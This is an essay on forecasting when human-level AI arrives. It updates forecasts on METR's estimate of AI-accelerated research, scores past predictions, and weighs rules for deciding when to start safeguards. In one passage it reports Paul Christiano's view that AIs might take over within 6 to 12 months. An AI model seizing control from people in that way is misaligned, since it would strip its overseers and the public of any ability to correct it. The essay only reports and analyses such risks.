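Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure the model was sound before METR published its estimate. If the model is sound, there is a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7. If it is flawed, the forecaster puts that chance at 30%. Suppose also that METR had a 60% chance of producing an estimate like the one it published if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 5% chance if it was smaller.

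| What is true | Probability before METR's estimate | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Model sound, speed-up at least 1.7 | 3% | 19% |
| Model sound, smaller speed-up | 77% | 38% |
| Model flawed, speed-up at least 1.7 | 6% | 36% |
| Model flawed, smaller speed-up | 14% | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why filtering alone is not enough. The filtered date of February 2027 applies only to the first row, which has just 19% of the probability. If the speed-up is as large as METR's estimate implies, the model is probably flawed, so its account of what happens next is doubtful too. A forecaster then has good reason to rely more on the simple extrapolations, as the group did when it considered them alongside the filtered model.

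Someone who trusts a model also has to consider that a surprising measurement may be wrong. In the second row, a smaller speed-up still has a 45% probability. Other evidence of a large speed-up would lower that figure, and Anthropic's own estimates provide some, although they come from the same company and partly from the same data.

The group looked for the fault in its model and reached no firm conclusion. One possible fault is the rate of progress it assumed. In August the model assumed that the ECI was rising by 15 points a year, which was Anthropic's rate on its own index before October 2025. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a model that assumes the old rate will give inaccurate forecasts for a company whose rate has changed.

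The group's tracking of *AI 2027* had a similar problem. In August it judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with AI's effect on software research much further behind than most other measures. In November it calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. AI's effect is very unlikely to have gone from well behind the scenario to well ahead of it in three months. The August estimate of that effect was probably too low, and METR's figure may also be somewhat too high.

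### How well the revision stands up

The main reason to doubt the size of the speed-up is that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Alternatively, METR suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide. Because the forecast depends on the fastest company, slower progress at other companies would not refute it, but it would be refuted if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

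AI's share of the acceleration is just as uncertain. The table repeats the calculation for other values, including the 1.3 and 3 that would not have surprised METR.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |

An acceleration of 1.4 times would have surprised few people who follow the subject, because it implies an AI speed-up of at most 1.3 times, and Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

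The difference grows quickly when projected forward. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months, and at that pace the speed-up would be nearly 3.5 by May 2027. If it rose only to 1.3, the doubling time was about ten months and the speed-up would be 1.45 by May 2027. Both November values are within the range that METR considered possible.

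Public models provide partial evidence of the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at them could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument hard to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Two weeks after its report on Anthropic, METR published an assessment of public models, in which Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Their finding is consistent with the acceleration but can't establish how much of it AI caused.

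The strongest evidence against an early SAR is METR's finding, as reported in Bot Mutiny, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

This finding is consistent with METR's estimate of the pace, because an AI that sets up experiments in minutes can double the pace of research while people still choose which ideas to pursue. But a company would not prefer a SAR to its best researchers unless the AI could also come up with the ideas. The lack of independent contributions is therefore a reason to doubt the filtered date of February 2027, since in those histories AI already had a typical researcher's judgment by September. P-Zero Research's results point the other way, but they cover only tasks with checkable answers,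 where AI is at its best.

Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November revision but thinks much of it came late. He puts the chance of the SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also asks what anyone had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (its document on the model's abilities and risks).

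Mowshowitz is right about part of the revision. The system card appeared after the group's August forecast, and the group's model had given a speed-up of 1.7 less than a 4% chance, so 1.5 should already have seemed high. Some of the revision could therefore have come in September. METR's figure still added evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast, and an outside evaluator with access to the data had now reached a similar figure. Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes in response, as one would expect from someone who had believed the companies earlier.

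### Other forecasters and the sceptics

Several others changed their forecasts in the same weeks. In three days of talks and an interview, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon. By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier endorsed a forecast for AGI whose 80% interval spanned at least 50 years, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

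These forecasts concern different events. Christiano was describing a danger that could arrive within a year, while Patel and Sentinel were estimating when AI would reach a certain level of ability. The forecasts changed soon after METR's report and partly in response to it, so they are not independent of it.

The sceptics doubt different steps. Some think the acceleration may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, and its models are nearing the maximum scores on its benchmarks, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. Another year of fast progress, measured on harder tests and across several companies, would answer this group's doubts.

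Others accept the measurements but doubt that they apply to ordinary work. The AECI consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, and METR itself considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. A researcher can get a clear answer from an experiment and still not know what to try next. This objection is stronger against forecasts of TED-AI before 2028 than against forecasts of the SAR, because many parts of AI research have checkable results and most other professional work has fewer.

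A third group expects limits on computing power to end the acceleration. Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving research on a fixed stock of computing power, and Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the progress so far. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but that alone does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation. METR's analysis of bottlenecks might help settle this, but Anthropic redacted the details.

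## Scoring past forecasts and correcting for their errors

It will take years to find out which of these forecasters was right about human-level AI, but many shorter-range predictions about AI can already be checked. Scoring them can show whether forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early or too late, and whether correcting for that error would improve their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

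### Grading a probability or an interval

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025, so their score was (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. If AI had failed, they would have scored 0.0005.

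Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a person thinks an event is 30% likely. If they say so, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If they say 10% to sound more cautious, their expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse.

Scores also depend on the choice of questions. *Backtest*, a small trial of the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, used 20 questions about recent events, and the answer to 16 of them was yes. A program that gave every question a 70% chance of yes would have scored 0.17 without using any information about the events.

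One can grade intervals by counting how many contain the result. About eight in ten of a forecaster's 80% intervals should. Sometimes overconfidence is visible before the result is known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, readers could have answered "0 to 100%", but their intervals were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them (Carlini, 2025).

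A wide enough interval is always right, so a fair grade also has to penalise width. One common rule, the interval score, takes the width of an 80% interval and adds ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If human-level AI arrived in 2034, the interval 2027–2050 would score 23. The interval 2028–2032 would miss by two years and score 4 + 10 × 2, or 24, which is slightly worse.

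### Why shorter forecasts have to stand in

Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can fully grade a forecast of its date. A partial grade would be misleading because it favours late dates. Legg's 10% chance of arrival by 2018 gets a good score of 0.01, but someone who thought human-level AI was impossible gets a perfect zero, and will keep getting it until human-level AI arrives. Even then, there will be only one result, which is too few to separate skill from luck.

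Forecasters can instead be scored on things that can be checked within a few years, such as benchmark results, company revenue and the inputs to forecasting models. Checking inputs revealed the error in Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress decades before her model's median date.

A forecaster's general record is a less reliable guide to their AI forecasts than their record on AI questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters who are well calibrated on elections and wars may therefore be poorly calibrated on AI.

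### Where AI beat the forecasts

The Olympiad forecast comes from the same 2022 tournament whose forecasts Hadshar fed into Epoch AI's compute model. The tournament covered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of them had answers by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

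| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% each time. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate.

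The typical member of each group failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a forecaster who expects AI to fall below its trend line should be able to say why. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

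Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and still underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had made some of his forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

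| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
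| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LEAP's median expert was further off than Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, expecting 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

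The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts predicted much too slow a pace. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that he was poorly calibrated. Todd's explanation of the misses is more useful. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal numbers of percentage points, when going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

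Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 round of Grace's survey (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of those, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

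A result in 2026 doesn't strictly refute a median of 2054, but other groups' forecasts were also far too low. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

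### A survey that came close

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
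|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

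The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but some respondents had an easier question because they answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a model that scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median forecast made before o3 proved too low within weeks, a full year before the deadline.

The group's probability forecasts were no better than chance. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26. Three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but the weapons forecast was low because respondents hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful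 help.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

### Where forecasts came too early

Two much older forecasts made the opposite error, expecting human-level AI decades too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

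Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected many such predictions for a study in 2012. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' dates were also much like those of non-experts and like earlier dates that had already failed. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who cites research from that year as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public. That goes a little too far. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the study is better evidence that experts and non-experts gave similar dates than that they were equally accurate.

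Old predictions are biased evidence because any prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed must have failed. Otherwise, human-level AI would already exist. These predictions would all have failed whether the true date was 2028 or 2128, so their failure rate doesn't indicate which date is more likely. The failures do show that confident experts can be wrong by decades, and that forecasters have long favored dates 15 to 25 years away for reasons other than evidence.

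More recent predictions have also failed. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The four that failed were Hinton's, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

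Five predictions chosen because they attracted attention are a poor sample, and some are hard to grade. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, without giving a probability to score. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, and thinks anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027* also predicted moderately faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

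Todd and most other forecasters thought AI would have no large effect on output or employment by 2026, and so far it hasn't had one. Open Philanthropy had noticed a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

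Forecasters don't underestimate progress in every technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

The people who forecast benchmarks best don't agree about when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in the tournament, where accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, although that comparison didn't cover arrival dates.

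Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil expects HLMI later than Lifland does, largely because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle their disagreement.

Measures of usefulness would be a better test, because the two sides expect different results. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models have become impressive as fast as people with early dates predicted, but useful only as fast as people with late dates predicted. Employment and output fit this description, but revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone expected. Companies can pay a great deal for a tool that makes their staff faster without replacing anyone, so high revenue may be better evidence of assistance than of replacement. It is therefore decent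 evidence for early automation of coding, where most of the tools are used, and weaker evidence for HLMI.

People also answer inconsistently when asked directly for arrival dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with a survey of the same people shortly afterwards. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. The two extra years are unlikely to explain the difference. Rewording the question would change such forecasts more than shifting them by a few years to correct for past errors.

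AI systems that make forecasts can't yet supply the missing track record. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody knows how quickly their performance drops on other kinds. The next direct evidence from the tournament comes in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, while AI specialists gave 9%. Only five specialists answered, so even a clear result will be weak evidence about specialists as a group.

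### How far to correct

The simplest correction shortens the remaining wait in proportion to the past error. In January 2026 Cotra named ten tasks that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20%. If she was well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted two clear successes, a video game and the hardest problem of that year's Olympiad. A simple computer game was probably a success too, and a publishable mathematics paper was one "in spirit". No AI had organised a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, an event she expected in ten years would arrive in about seven or eight.

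She declined, with good reason, to apply it mechanically to her larger forecasts. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Most jobs are more like the wedding, which requires months of dealing with other people, than like an Olympiad problem.

The error has also changed direction over the decades. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were far too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in Grace's 2016 survey in 2023 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasts made between 2022 and 2025 were mostly too late. A correction based only on the last few years assumes that forecasts will keep being too late. The recent errors also aren't independent, since the same few models raised the scores in mathematics, programming and time horizons.

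Before moving a date earlier because of a run of underestimates, a forecaster also needs to check whether they have already corrected for it. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If he now moved his dates earlier because of his misses from early 2025, he would be correcting the same errors twice. The relevant evidence is the forecasts made since the last correction, and if those still miss mostly in one direction, more correction is due.

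LEAP offers a rare chance to see how much forecasters correct their predictions, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century) and agriculture at level 9 (the millennium).

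| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in the 2022 tournament, moved further, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

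Such a small change after nine months of surprises could mean the panel was slow to respond to news, a pattern Nordhaus found in economic forecasts. It could also be reasonable, since someone who already expected AI to match electricity by 2040 needn't change that view because AI passed a benchmark three years earlier than forecast. The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to judge. In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These forecasters had seen AI beat their earlier benchmark forecasts, but they still hadn't raised their capability forecasts enough.

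The two records therefore support different corrections to different parts of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to be able to do an accountant's work in six years, and firms to hand the work over two years after that. If capabilities arrive 1.4 times as fast as expected and firms take twice as long, the first wait shrinks to 4.3 years and the second grows to four. AI can then do the work nearly two years earlier than expected, but still replaces accountants in about eight years. A forecast of the SAR mainly needs the correction for faster capabilities, with some allowance for research that is hard to specify or check.

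## Preparing before the date is known

Correcting for past errors can improve a forecast, but forecasters will still disagree about the date, and people have to decide whether to take some protective measures long before anyone knows who was right. They can often decide without agreeing on a date, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both have good reason to start the same project today.

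### What a delay gives up

A measure's lead time is the time from deciding to start it until it works. Waiting is safe if people can count on at least that much warning. Ord imagines a town near a volcano that some experts think could erupt within a year and others think will take ten years or more. An evacuation plan is quick to make and helps even if the eruption comes soon. Earthworks to divert the lava take much longer, so they help only if the eruption comes late and the town started early. Ord thinks the mayor should work on both.

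For AI, suppose a safeguard takes four years to build, and the choice is to start in December 2026 or five years later.

| When AI arrives | If work starts now | If work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2030 | Not ready | Not ready |
| December 2030 to December 2035 | Ready | Not ready |
| After December 2035 | Ready | Ready |

We lose the safeguard because of the delay only if AI arrives between years 4 and 9. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of arrival in that window, multiplied by the benefit of having the safeguard, is greater than the cost of starting early. A forecaster who expects AI early and gives the window a 25% chance should start now if the benefit is more than 4 times the cost. For a forecaster who expects AI late and gives the window a 7% chance, the benefit would have to be more than about 14 times the cost.

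These percentages are realistic. The probability that human-level AI arrives in the window is roughly 23% under both Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve and Ord's much later one, and 6% even under Laplace's rule, which uses only the seventy years of failure to build it. A forecaster who is nearly sure that it will arrive by 2029 gives the window almost no probability and should spend the money on faster measures.

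The extra cost of starting early is less than the full price of the safeguard, because those who wait will usually have to pay for it too. Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million and money earns 5% a year after inflation. Paying for it in five years would cost $78 million in today's money, or nothing if AI has already arrived. The early forecaster puts the chance that AI will arrive within those five years at 55%, and the late forecaster puts it at 6%.

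| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the delay forfeits the safeguard | 25% | 7% |
| Expected cost of waiting | $35 million | $74 million |
| Extra cost of starting now | $65 million | $26 million |
| Benefit needed to justify starting now | $260 million | $375 million |

The gap between the two forecasters is much smaller than it looks from "4 times" and "14 times". The early forecaster sees a greater chance that the safeguard will be needed in the window, but also a greater chance that AI will arrive before the safeguard is finished, which would waste the money. If the safeguard is worth $500 million, both should start now, even if they still disagree about the date.

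Few people decide to wait five years, but they can end up doing so one year at a time. By the figures of the forecaster who expects human-level AI later, waiting one year carries only a 1.4% chance of losing the safeguard, and a year later the same reasoning supports waiting another year. Anyone who puts off a measure should therefore also say what would make them start it.

### How much warning to expect

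Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are close, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups didn't react, even when they were coughing. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

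Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AI would produce many signs of progress, but none that would let people act without embarrassment. People could dispute each sign, since an impressive result can always mean that the task was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly they learned that chess was easier for computers than they had thought.

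Yudkowsky's historical examples are striking but selective. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many other people have said "fifty years" and been right. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling can't serve as a warning.

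A reader of his essay compared the wait to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. If each roll is a year, the chance of arrival is 5% every year, and the median date stays 13 or 14 years away for as long as the wait continues. Someone who plans to start a four-year project when the median is four years away will therefore never start it.

Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that disagreement would continue has held up well. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the closest thing to an alarm so far. It led several forecasters to move their dates to 2027 or 2028, while others accepted the measurements and still expected superintelligence much later. But Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the evidence. Time horizons give the public a measure of progress that did not exist in 2017, and forecasters learned a good deal from it during 2026. Ord's claim is therefore too strong if it means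 that people learn nothing by waiting. Still, people can wait for clear evidence before starting a preparation that takes four years only if that evidence arrives four years before the preparation is needed, and the present evidence can't even settle whether AI will replace human researchers next year.

Outsiders may also get less warning than insiders. Yudkowsky pointed out that the leading project determines when a technology arrives, so what an average researcher knows is a poor guide to the timing. Outsiders may not know about new models that AI companies use before releasing them, or about the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

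The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a story to argue against waiting to prepare. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. In an earlier version, from a 2014 newspaper article he wrote with the physicist Stephen Hawking and others, humanity answers, "OK, call us when you get here". The argument doesn't depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Overcoming Bias' review of the book, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's own estimate of about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

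Yudkowsky concludes from the story that anyone who says nothing needs doing yet should be able to produce a schedule of when each piece of work should start, counting back from the arrival. He thinks someone without a schedule is probably procrastinating.

The decision is harder than in the story, where the aliens have announced that they are coming. Human-level AI might not arrive for a century, and people can choose not to build it, whereas the people in the story have no say in whether the aliens come. The delay calculation accounts for uncertainty about the date by multiplying the benefit by a probability. But it also assumes that somebody knows which safeguard to build, and working that out is often harder than accounting for the uncertain date.

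### Choosing when people dispute the probabilities

Suppose the safeguard is worth $300 million. The early forecaster would start now because they require a benefit of at least $260 million, while the late forecaster requires $375 million and would wait. A reader who trusts them equally can average their probabilities, which gives a 16% probability for the window and lowers the required benefit to about $285 million. The safeguard is worth slightly more than that, so the reader should start now.

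Averaging forecasts is little help when committee members reject one another's numbers. Decision analysts call it deep uncertainty when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how their actions lead to results or how likely the possible conditions are. One way to choose without probabilities is minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does in a given future than the best option for that future. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

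| When AI arrives | Regret if work starts now | Regret if work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $100 million | 0 |
| 2033 | 0 | $278 million |
| 2045 | $22 million | 0 |
| Largest regret | $100 million | $278 million |

If AI arrives in 2029, starting early wastes $100 million. If it arrives in 2033, starting early gains $200 million after costs, while waiting loses $78 million on an unfinished safeguard. If it arrives in 2045, the safeguard is ready either way, and waiting saves $22 million. The rule therefore favours starting now.

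The committee should be careful with this result, because minimax regret ignores how likely arrival is. With these costs, it favours an early start whenever the benefit is more than $122 million, whether the chance of arrival in the window is 25% or one in a million. The recommendation also depends on which futures the committee lists. It reverses if a member adds one in which an early failure discredits all later safety work, at a cost of $400 million. Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which also avoids probabilities, picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. It favours waiting here, because waiting can lose at most $78 million, compared with $100 million for an early start.

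Ord warns against the related mistake of choosing a plan to avoid *feeling* regret. People don't want to look like a "chump" for spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless, but the project can have been a good bet even if that happens.

Robust decision making, developed largely by researchers associated with RAND, is more useful to the committee than either rule. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that it looks for robust options rather than a clear optimum. Analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it to cope with them, and test it again. In the committee's case, they would find that waiting fails if AI arrives in 2031–2035, and that starting now fails if AI arrives earlier or the work overruns. They might then add a rough, one-year version of the safeguard to cover the early dates.

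With this method, members also need to agree only on whether the chance of arrival in the window is above or below a threshold. If starting early costs an extra $45 million and the safeguard is worth $300 million, starting early is worthwhile when that chance is above 15%. Estimates of 20% and 40% both favor starting early, so members who hold them don't need to resolve their difference.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends treating AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. They prepare responses without waiting for consensus on its probability, because the war is plausible and its consequences would be severe. That is a good reason to write a contingency plan, which is cheap, but a weaker reason to build something expensive. Planners can imagine far more plausible disasters than they can afford to prevent, so they still have to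 consider probabilities when choosing among them.

### Objections to starting early

People who prepare for an event that doesn't come may be ignored next time. Ord expects some of this when 2027 ends, because many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He thinks that if AI arrives late, the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence by then. The early forecaster above gives a 75% chance that AI will not arrive in the five-year window, so a public campaign that presents arrival in that window as a fact will probably embarrass its supporters.

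Stating the probability is part of the remedy. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The burden of the response also matters. People put up with fire alarms, most of which are false, because leaving a building takes ten minutes, but they would not put up with an alarm that closed the building for a year. The objection is therefore serious for measures that place a heavy burden on the public, but slight for research, planning and measurement.

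Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. At the start of 2017 nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so rules written then for the most advanced AI might have missed what mattered. Suppose the late forecaster sees a 1 in 4 chance that an early safeguard will have to be completely rebuilt. That adds as much as $25 million to the cost of starting early and raises the benefit needed to justify it from $375 million to more than $700 million. By this calculation, an early start makes most sense for work that will be useful whatever technology emerges, such as training inspectors or negotiating who may inspect whom.

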